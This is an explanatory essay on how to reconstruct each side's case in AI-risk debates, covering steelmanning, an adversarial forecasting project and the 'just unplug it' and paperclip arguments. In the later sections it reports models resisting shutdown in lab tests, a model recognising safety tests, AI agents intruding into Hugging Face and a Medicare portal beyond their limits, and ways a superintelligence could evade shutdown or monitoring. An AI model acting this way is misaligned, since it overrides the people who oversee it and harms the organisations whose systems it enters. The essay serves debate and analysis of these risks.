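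Length is a weaker clue. Six paragraphs on whether a company would notice suggest that the columnist has come across a better argument than the one he started with, namely that people would see the trouble coming and step in. But he may have written at length only because he knows the subject well. A point he dismisses in a clause may be trivial or hard to answer, and a reader can't tell which from the article. Readers can use these clues to decide what to look up, but not to recover an argument the critic left out altogether.

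### Finding the side's own case

The arguments a critic left out have to come from people who hold the view, and it is hard to know which of those people to read. Fame is a poor guide, as Coxon's case showed.

It is better to ask the side itself for recommendations. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (March 2024) describes a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events. To find experts worried about AI risk, the researchers took recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the subject, and from people close to the foundation. They also asked the sceptics in the project to read a series of essays that the foundation's staff had recommended. A reader without such contacts can look at whom a side's careful writers cite when they aren't arguing with anyone.

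The statement should be recent because authors revise their views and correct misreadings. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has since published two follow-up essays and a guide to common points of confusion, and they plan a book for 2027. A critic who relies only on the first essay may repeat a misreading that Narayanan and Kapoor have already answered.

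### Repairing the argument

The professor's claim is weak as it stands. A chess program acts as though it wants to win, so the sceptic has to say that this isn't real wanting. A worried reader can reply that the distinction makes no difference to the person losing the game.

*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises in arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The professor's claim mixes a definitional premise, about what counts as wanting, with a causal one, about what training puts into a machine. The sceptic can drop the definitional premise and keep the causal one. The repaired argument would be that nobody has good evidence that training will produce AIs that want to harm large numbers of people. It also needs the premise that a forecast of extinction should rest on evidence, not on theory alone.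 Many sceptics accept that premise, so although a worried reader may have a good answer to the repaired argument, that answer would address something sceptics believe.

Adding premises makes the argument stronger but less likely to be one that anyone holds. Suppose a typical sceptic has an 80% chance of accepting each premise a reader adds, independently of the others. The chance of accepting all of them is 51% after three additions and 33% after five.

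Aikin and Casey call an over-improved argument an iron man, and one of their examples in *Don't Feed The Trolls* shows how it can harm a critic. In a 2012 television interview, Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in Congress, how his party's refusal ever to raise taxes fit with Ronald Reagan's record of raising them. Cantor denied that Reagan had raised taxes, and his spokesman broke in to say, wrongly, that Stahl had her facts wrong. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that income tax rates were far lower by the end of Reagan's cuts than when he took office. That claim is much easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and the blogger used it to call Stahl dishonest. Improving Cantor's argument made Stahl look as though she had attacked a straw man.

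A sceptic could be unfair to the columnist in the same way, by replacing the professor's claim with the repaired version and then accusing the columnist of distorting it. The columnist quoted the professor accurately. If he went on to dismiss all sceptics, his fault was weak-manning.

Aikin and Casey don't condemn every improvement. A philosophy teacher who turns a student's muddled objection into a good one shows him how to contribute. They think that improving an argument becomes a fallacy in roughly four situations:

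- the improved argument is still unlikely to be relevant or to succeed;
- it would take more time than people have, and they have clearer issues to discuss;
- answering this speaker would encourage more bad arguments;
- earlier critics would appear to have attacked a straw man, as Stahl did.

In Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, they use the same distinction to argue that open-mindedness has limits.

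### Is steelmanning a good habit?

Rob Bensinger, the MIRI researcher who defended Yudkowsky's position against Amodei, objects to steelmanning because it is inaccurate, not because he worries about wasting time on bad arguments. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), he points out that what a person believes is a factual question, so someone who replaces the belief with a better one gets the answer wrong. He thinks people should put most of their effort into describing opponents' beliefs and reasoning correctly, and that steelmanning is a useful skill to use occasionally.

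Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Yudkowsky both dislike being steelmanned. Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison".

A commenter on *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* explained how an improved version of an argument can be weaker than the original. Suppose a woman holds a position for five reasons. She leaves out one because it seems too obvious to mention and two because they are too subtle for a short post, and she words the remaining two loosely. A listener who improves those two may still have a weaker case than hers. Readers of a hostile summary are worse off, because an opponent has chosen which reasons they see.

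*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (January 2024) is a reply to Bensinger. Its author later recalled Steven Kaas's 2008 remark that anyone interested in producing truth will fix their opponents' arguments for them, and complained that by 2017 the same community had come to call this bad. He also argued that people often understand what an opponent has written without being able to write it convincingly themselves, and can still learn something by improving it. But he thought someone who would state the view very badly should admit to not understanding it.

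A commenter on Bensinger's post made a similar case about philosophy papers. When one paper attacks another, its readers mainly want to know whether the conclusion is true, so they need to hear about a good argument close to the bad one, even if the other author didn't think of it.

Another commenter there defended steelmanning for AI risk in particular, arguing that people who find the first arguments for the danger convincing are more likely to read the rest, so the best-informed people may lean towards worry. A reasonable sceptic's objection may look naive only because the sceptic never studied the standard replies, and could still contain a good point. The commenter suggested drawing out that point, or paying reasonable sceptics to study the arguments more deeply. Field's survey, in which most experts had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, fits the first half of this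 reasoning.

Most of the disagreement about steelmanning disappears once one separates the question of what sceptics believe from the question of whether AI is dangerous. One commenter on the 2024 reply described this as steelmanning positions rather than people. A reader who builds a better argument than any sceptic holds should use it to think about the danger, but should not call it the sceptics' argument. Yudkowsky, who criticises steelmanning, makes an exception for people who know a subject only from a bad popular version, whom he compares to someone who learned quantum mechanics from the spiritual author Deepak Chopra. A reader who has seen only a hostile summary is in that position, so Yudkowsky would let them repair the argument until they can check it with someone who holds the view.

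### The ideological Turing test

In a 2011 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check a rebuilt argument, the ideological Turing test. Someone passes by stating an opposing view "as clearly and persuasively" as the people who hold it. The economist Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a human.

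Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberals with social science doctorates. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. If the judges couldn't tell the six apart, the impostor would get about a sixth of the votes.

The judges have to hold the view being imitated. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than he would fool conservatives. Caplan also wanted to compare similar people, such as economists with economists, rather than a scholar with a television host. Another reader thought that people in a minority have an advantage because they hear the majority's views all the time. That would help a worried researcher in a sceptical university department,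 and a sceptic who works among AI safety researchers.

A third reader noticed that Caplan's own post had cut the opening words of Krugman's claim, "In my experience with these things", which turned a personal impression into a general statement about conservatives.

The law professor Ilya Somin took the test in public and reported the result in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011). More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But they knew beforehand that he was a libertarian, which he thought made them more suspicious. He also thought that using too little aggressive rhetoric had hurt his score. A test that rewards tone measures acting as well as understanding, so Bensinger cares only whether someone can describe the substance of a view, not whether they can copy its jargon.

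A written version could avoid both problems. Researchers could collect five short statements of the sceptical case from sceptics and one from a worried writer, edit them into the same plain style, remove the names and ask other sceptics to identify the worried writer's statement. Nobody seems to have published a blind test of this kind on AI risk.

Caplan thought the test could also show who is right. He wrote that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if learning to explain it nearly always leads to agreement. This wouldn't settle much about AI, because both camps include people who can explain the other side's case and still reject it.

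### When opponents talk to each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's project came closest to such a test. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read, forecast, argued online and held video calls in pairs, where they had to summarise each other's views. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

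| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI will exceed people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
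| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the worried experts lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, so the arguments in the project explain little of the change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which four months of discussion also moved neither side much.

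The participants understood each other fairly well. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups said that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people can probably control the technology. The sceptics also argued that we lack the evidence to be confident that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people, but the worried experts' list had no separate entry for this. That argument is almost exactly the repaired version of the professor's claim, and the worried experts gave it less prominence than the sceptics did, even after weeks of talking to them.

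A reader of the Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics, too, had left out an argument. They didn't mention the first one on the worried experts' own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. The omission may not be serious, because the Institute quotes only one worried expert making that argument. The sceptics also gave much more weight than the worried experts did to the argument that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely. That argument comes naturally to someone who thinks the danger is unlikely, but the worried experts mostly didn't think so and didn't need it. The sceptics had partly done what Bensinger warns about, and improved the other side's case according to their own assumptions.

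This falls short of Caplan's test because the Institute judged for itself whether the lists matched and didn't ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. Some participants said unprompted that their opponents hadn't. The researchers also chose participants who could explain themselves and work with others, so columnists might do worse.

The project did correct the picture of what sceptics think. A member of the sceptical group wrote on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's newsletter, that the group broadly agreed even a risk of 0.1% to 1% is "frighteningly high" and that the risk rises over longer periods. A hostile summary that reported only their 0.12% estimate would make them sound unconcerned.

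Scholars who have joined adversarial collaborations on other subjects report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of these said they had learned when each side's theory holds. In the subtitle of *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the journal version of the AI project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) describe the project as exploring the limits of the method.

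Two well-known teams of writers have also described their disagreement together. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, appeared in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Members of the two teams debated each other at least three times, according to the *AI 2027* team's reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project). Five of them then signed a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

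The *AI 2027* team and Kapoor and Narayanan both signed a statement that describes each side's view, so a reader can use it as a summary that the people who hold those views have already checked. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to be continuous but to speed up sharply once AIs automate AI research, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to stay gradual. According to a machine-written abstract, the two teams agree that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself, and that developers should face independent audits.

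The statement doesn't show that the exchange changed how anyone understood the other side, because nobody measured that understanding beforehand. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor's guide has a section on why it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. If they are right, readers' own reconstructions will probably contain mistakes they can't see.

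### Asking a language model

Most readers can't question Kokotajlo or Narayanan, but they can ask a chatbot for the other side's best case. Mowshowitz thought a language model would summarise the pessimists far better than Amodei had. He may be right, but the recent tests of models, which cover politics and other public controversies, give reasons for caution.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics. Changing only the terms in a question, from those one side prefers to those the other side prefers, moved the models' answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Building one side's assumptions into the question moved them by 1.14 points. Changing only the terms made open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of matched question pairs, compared with 4.2% for three closed commercial models.

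A hostile summary is full of such wording. Someone who pastes one into a chatbot and asks why "doomers" or "denialists" believe this gives the model the critic's terms and assumptions along with the question. The models also shifted towards the politics of users who described themselves as liberal, so a model that knows its user is a sceptic may lean towards scepticism. The study measured which side the models took but not how well they could explain the other, so a model that leans towards its user could still describe an opponent accurately.

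Telling a model whom to speak for also changes what it says. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to answer as a voter, a legislator or a judge, and treated the resulting positions as belonging to the role, not as fixed commitments of the model. A reader who wants the case as Thorstad or Yudkowsky would put it can ask a model to answer as that person. But the answer is only the model's guess, and can contain premises the person rejects.

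In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people recognised an AI opponent about three times in four, but did no better than chance at recognising a human one. GPT-4 is now an old model, and participants judged whether their opponent was human, not whether it sincerely held the view. Those who thought they were debating an AI also moved further towards their opponent's position. This is only a correlation, but if it reflects a real tendency, readers may be too quick to accept a chatbot's account.

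A reader can reduce these problems by asking for each side's case separately. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used a similar method, in which two AI systems argued opposite sides of claims about COVID-19 and climate change before judges who already had strong beliefs. Researchers can check judges' verdicts on such claims against established facts, which they can't do for a forecast of extinction.

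A sensible way to use a chatbot is to start a new conversation, leave out one's own opinion, and ask the question twice, once in each camp's terms. Any difference between the two answers probably comes from the wording. The reader can then ask who holds each premise and where they say so, and look up the passages, because a chatbot can invent sources. Chatbots are useful for finding names and missing premises, but they can't replace reading the passages, since a chatbot may approve a summary that people who hold the view would reject.

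## Two reconstructions: "just unplug it" and "AI will kill everyone"

A reader can try the five steps on a famous caricature of each camp. The sceptics are often reduced to a question that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016. The worried camp is caricatured as fearing a machine that turns everyone into paperclips.

### Schmidt's question

Someone asked Schmidt about a scenario in which an AI wipes out humanity. Swoboda and colleagues quote him asking in reply whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. A critic looking for a weak argument could stop there, leaving the reader with a single claim that one person made ten years ago.

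Schmidt's longer answer in Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* changes the claim. He imagined a race in which people turn off computers while the AI moves itself to others, until "we can't turn it off". So he already knew critics' usual reply to "just unplug it". He called the race a movie plot because "the state of the earth currently does not support any of these scenarios". This was reasonable to say about the computers of 2016, but dropping the word "currently" turns it into a claim about all future machines.

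Schmidt also made two poor points that don't bear on whether the danger is real, so a reader repairing the argument can drop them. He said that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had both warned about AI, were not computer scientists. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he added that Musk had put money into OpenAI, which was promoting the kind of AI Musk had warned about.

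Schmidt has since changed his mind. In 2023 he called AI an existential risk, though Swoboda and colleagues note that he was thinking of malicious people more than of a superintelligence. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, quotes him telling ABC News, "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it." When his interviewer suggested that such a system might be able to resist, he answered that "in theory" there had better be somebody with a hand on the plug, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*. The ability to unplug AI had reassured him in 2016, but by 2024 he thought somebody had to prepare to do it. A critic who uses his 2016 question to show what sceptics think today is quoting a man who no longer agrees with it, so the reader has to find people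 who do.

### From the plug to the checkpoints

Steven Pinker wants people to step in earlier. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he imagined a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof, and advised, "Don't build one."

This sounds as flippant as Schmidt's question when quoted alone, but Pinker gave reasons for it. He cited the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that an AI that designed a better chip would still need factories, energy and materials from around the world to make it. Without human cooperation, Pinker wrote, such an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He also argued that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it. Another of his reasons, that he knew of no project to build a general AI, is now out of date, because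 several companies say they aim to build one, against his advice.

Four AI researchers, including a Google vice president, developed the point about dependence in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas et al., 2023). One species may drive another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing the environment it needs, but they argued that none of these yet applies to AI, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. In their view, a superintelligence would have reason to kill us only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres. People could intervene at each major step towards that, which they called a "natural checkpoint", and robotics is advancing more slowly than software. An AI that controlled weapons of mass destruction could also kill many people, but governments would first have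 to build such weapons, and others could try to stop them.

Richards and colleagues also treat the checkpoints as "red flags" that would show when a hypothetical danger had become pressing, so their argument is partly about timing. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could cause extinction and want some research on it to continue, but they deny that it should rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They compare it to an asteroid strike, a known danger on which the world spends little.

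They discuss one serious objection, that an AI might persuade people to build what it needs. They propose teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing tools against it, as companies do with phishing emails. This answer is weak because phishing still fools some people, and a superintelligence would be far more persuasive than today's scammers.

Swoboda and colleagues combined these sources into the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

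1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

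They conclude that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence may arrive and may have goals that conflict with ours, so their case doesn't depend on doubts about what AI can do. In their version, unplugging the AI, as Schmidt suggested, is only the last of five checkpoints.

Only the decision whether to build a superintelligence comes before it exists. Swoboda and colleagues think the other four offer little protection. By definition, a superintelligence far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and persuasion. It could make money in financial markets, win over the public and gain access nobody had granted. It could prepare for a shutdown by keeping copies of itself elsewhere, or by entangling itself with power grids and banks so deeply that switching it off would do great damage.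 Amodei says that in laboratory tests, models from the major developers have already sometimes acted to avoid being shut down.

This objection is strong against "just turn it off" but less complete against Richards and colleagues. An AI that could persuade people to run its power stations would still need those people until robots could replace them, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. Humanity might then survive without being in charge, which people worried about AI risk also count as a catastrophe.

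The objection also assumes that people face a full superintelligence from the start. If AI's abilities grow over years, there may be a period when systems are strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to escape correction. The sceptics' case depends on such a period occurring, and on people noticing the trouble and acting on it.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would manage this even before a superintelligence exists. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, so developers may not recognise a dangerous one in time, and competition gives them a reason to play down what they find. As evidence, they cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, which no laboratory joined.

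### Noticing and acting in 2026

The events of 2026 support the sceptics' view that companies will act. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Anthropic described pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). In September, OpenAI said it would pause the training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal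 safety tests*, 2026).

These were expensive decisions by competing companies, and in 2025 Swoboda and colleagues saw no good reason to expect them. The shelved release is the sceptics' best example, because OpenAI found the problem before the public had the model. The pauses are weaker evidence because they came only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, each company decided for itself when to restart, and nothing obliged its competitors to stop.

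The record on noticing what AI agents have done is worse. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the incident during a wide review of its models' behaviour, which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the entry by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency about four weeks later, on 10 September, and staff there saw the email the next day.

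The Australian government had not noticed either. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that without the company's email the breach "might not have been discovered". He said OpenAI had delayed to learn more of the facts, and that it should have given a warning even with partial information. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the attack on its systems in July, four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

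A sceptic can answer that the Australian incident was small, and that people could hardly overlook the construction of a fully automated economy. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the argument depends on people noticing small incidents, because those are supposed to be the warnings that come in time. OpenAI's later search shows that a company can find such incidents if it looks hard enough. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and is spending over $500,000 a day on the search.

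A rough calculation shows why sceptics find several checkpoints reassuring and how that reassurance could be mistaken. Suppose a dangerous AI has to pass five checkpoints. At each one, people have a 50% chance of noticing the danger and, if they notice, a 90% chance of stopping it. They then have a 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%, chance of stopping it somewhere. But this assumes that missing the danger at one checkpoint makes people no more likely to miss it at the next. If there is a 20% chance that their monitoring can't detect the danger at all, the figure falls to about 76%, and extra checkpoints can never raise it above 80%. The pauses are a reason to think the 90% is realistic. The long list of organisations that OpenAI had to inform suggests that one gap in monitoring can hide many incidents at once.

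### Is the repaired argument the sceptics' own?

The repaired argument has four premises. A dangerous AI would need things that people control and that take a long time to automate. AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for weaker systems to cause visible trouble first. People will notice that trouble. Companies and governments will then stop, and so will their competitors. If all four are true, AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

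Pinker, like Richards and colleagues, at least outlines the first three premises. Richards and colleagues write that we will know in advance when the risk is becoming more credible. But neither Pinker nor Richards and colleagues argue that competitors will stop. Richards and colleagues say what people *should* do if governments start building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, and Pinker writes "Don't build one" as though humanity were a single builder. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the argument needs cooperation, but they offer this as a criticism. A reader who adds the fourth premise and defends it with the pauses of 2026 has improved on the published argument and should say so.

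The addition is small enough that many sceptics would probably accept it. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also argued that people can probably control the technology and that extinction would require many things to go wrong. So the repaired argument is close to a view that real sceptics hold. Attributing it to Schmidt would make it an iron man, because he never gave most of these premises and has since moved towards the worried camp.

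The "just unplug it" argument was right that AI runs on machines that people own and supply, and that people sometimes do stop, even when they lose a lot by stopping. But it left out how people would find out in time that they needed to stop, and what to do about a competitor who keeps his own machine running.

People worried about AI risk accept much of this argument too. Swoboda and colleagues note that the 2023 letter asking for a pause can be read as an attempt to use a checkpoint. Sceptics conclude from the checkpoints that people will probably stop in time, while campaigners conclude that somebody has to make them stop.

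### The paperclip machine

The caricature of the worried camp is that somebody tells a machine to make paperclips, the machine turns everything into paperclips, and therefore everyone is certain to die. Critics have come close to writing this. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* attributes to "AI doomers" the belief that AI will kill everybody, even in northern Siberia and Antarctica, because people "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In Pinker's version, a machine turns all the matter in the reachable universe into paperclips, "including our possessions and bodies".

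The quotation about atoms comes from Yudkowsky, although the Truthdig writer introduces it as the view of a group. Pinker attributes the paperclip scenario only to "existential guardians". He names one expert, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and quotes him as an ally. Russell said that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes this as a sign that safe AI will come from ordinary engineering. But Russell also wrote *Human Compatible*, a book about how people could lose control of AI, and Swoboda and colleagues cite him for a serious version of the story Pinker mocks, that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted. A reader who looked up Russell would therefore soon find the other side's case.

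Pinker mostly argues that the scenario refutes itself. He thinks it requires people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant. His point about the AI fails because, as he wrote earlier in the same article, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." A machine could understand that people don't want to become paperclips and still not care.

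His point about the designers is better. People worried about AI answer that tests can mislead. Amodei reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some safety tests that it was being tested, and that a model which knows this can behave well until the test is over. People could also hand over control gradually, giving AI systems more to do each year because the last year had gone well.

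### What the worried camp puts forward

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the most recent full statement by the camp's best-known pessimists. They argue that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well, and nobody knows what motives this leaves inside it. They expect those motives to differ from the intended ones. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people used their intelligence to invent sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence with unintended motives would have a use for the resources people live on, and it would win any conflict over them. They add that people could not learn from this failure, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

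Their conclusion, like their title, is conditional, and they want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The caricature drops the condition and presents their warning as an unconditional prediction.

Joseph Carlsmith made a more cautious case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote in 2021 at Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. In the table, "powerful AI" is short for systems that, in his description, outperform the best people at important tasks, make plans and act on them, and understand what having power over people would let them do.

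| Premise | Yudkowsky and Soares | Carlsmith | Amodei's moderate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful AI | Assumed ("if") | 65% | Very likely within a few years |
| They will have strong reasons to build and use it | Assumed | 80% | Taken for granted |
| Safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Nearly certain with today's methods | 40% | Not needed |
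| Some systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage | Nearly certain | 65% | Plausible, with or without a drive for power |
| They will permanently take control from nearly everyone | Nearly certain | 40% | Plausible |
| This would be an existential catastrophe | Certain, since everyone dies | 95% | Yes |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. One of the most careful arguments from the worried camp therefore puts the risk far below certainty. Many of the people who cite it still find a risk of 5% or 10% frightening.

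### Amodei's moderate version

Amodei's "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimists' case starts from the observation that AI models develop many strange and unwanted behaviours, for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to carry out longer tasks, and some will be destructive, at first on a small scale. If models become very capable while people still can't control them reliably, one of these behaviours could threaten humanity.

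He describes several ways this could happen, and his argument doesn't depend on any one of them. Models are trained on a lot of science fiction about AI rebellions, and might come to expect themselves to rebel. They might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. They might conclude that they are in a video game whose object is to defeat the other players. They might develop something like a violent or paranoid personality. None of these cases requires the AI to reason that power would help it reach a goal.

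Each separate route to disaster that Amodei adds raises the total probability, whereas each premise added to Carlsmith's chain lowers it. With ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If better training and testing halved the chance for each route, the total would be about 4.9%. The assumption of independence matters here as much as it does for the sceptics' checkpoints. Amodei gives a reason to think that the failures of different companies' models would be linked, because the companies use similar training methods and may all make the same mistake.

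Near-certain pessimists regard this version as true but too weak. Mowshowitz called it an "extremely modest and obvious claim" because it shows only that things could get out of control, not that they probably will. His reaction is a useful check on the reconstruction because he is much more worried than Amodei and still accepts the premises.

### Where Grace's objections bite

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts looks for weaknesses in the argument that AI poses an existential risk. Grace reduces the argument to three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will probably take control of the future from humans.

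Grace disputes the step about goals by distinguishing a system that always does whatever best serves one aim from one that only tends to bring something about. The first kind would have a reason to control everything. The second might resemble an employee who tries to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and never considers conquering the world. If the first kind is dangerous to its owners, companies have a reason not to buy it. A reader of her post replied that competition pushes companies toward it, since an AI told to accumulate money will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor.

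She also describes what the world would look like if each of her objections held. If one of them held, few systems would try to achieve things, because most customers would want programs that just turn an input into an output. That objection has weakened since 2022, because companies now sell agents that carry out tasks by themselves, as the one that entered the Medicare portal was doing.

Grace doubts that slightly wrong values would be fatal, because people's values differ and a future shaped by someone else's is not usually a disaster. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out one human value, such as a dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to drawing a face and forgetting the nose. AI systems that learn from photographs nearly always include the nose, and might learn values equally well. This is a strong reply to the idea behind the paperclip story, in which a programmer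 writes down a list of goals.

It is less convincing about what goes on inside a trained system. Another reader pointed out that anyone can check a face by looking at it, but values can be inferred only from behaviour, which is sometimes mistaken. Grace herself acknowledges that, in the worst case, a system might understand its situation and pretend to have the values its trainers want, and its real values could then be almost anything.

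Her objections to the step about control may be the most damaging to near-certainty. People are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and cooperate. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Building the atomic bomb took about 100,000 people several years, so an AI somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to outdo such a project alone. An AI system may also lack money, legal rights and people's trust. Taking over the world is so difficult that it would be a poor way to achieve most goals. Grace uses her own wish for romance as an example. Control of the universe would help if it took no effort, she writes, but it is far too difficult to be worth considering for that.

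The point about cooperation applies less to Amodei's version, because he imagines millions of copies of an AI working together at 10 to 100 times human speed, and Grace makes an exception for an entity as large as a society. She would still ask how much of that work served the AI's own purposes and how much served its owners. Amodei does not settle this, and the answer would determine whether a few misbehaving copies were a nuisance or a catastrophe.

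Some sceptics focus on how fast AI could improve. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that no leading model has ever originated a new type of AI architecture, and that people still define the goals and methods of any self-improvement. This counts against a sudden explosion of intelligence. Amodei wrote a month later that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up its next models, though that is still some way from an AI redesigning itself without people. Grace, too, finds the arguments for very fast growth unconvincing. But the basic case also allows AI systems to gain power slowly, by earning and accumulating it, so neither Carlsmith's argument nor Amodei's depends on an explosion.

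Grace's last objection applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and large corporations can do things that no individual can. They cause harm, but few people expect them to end the world. A worried reader can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or leave. Grace accepts that there may be a relevant difference of this kind, but she wants the argument about AI to state it.

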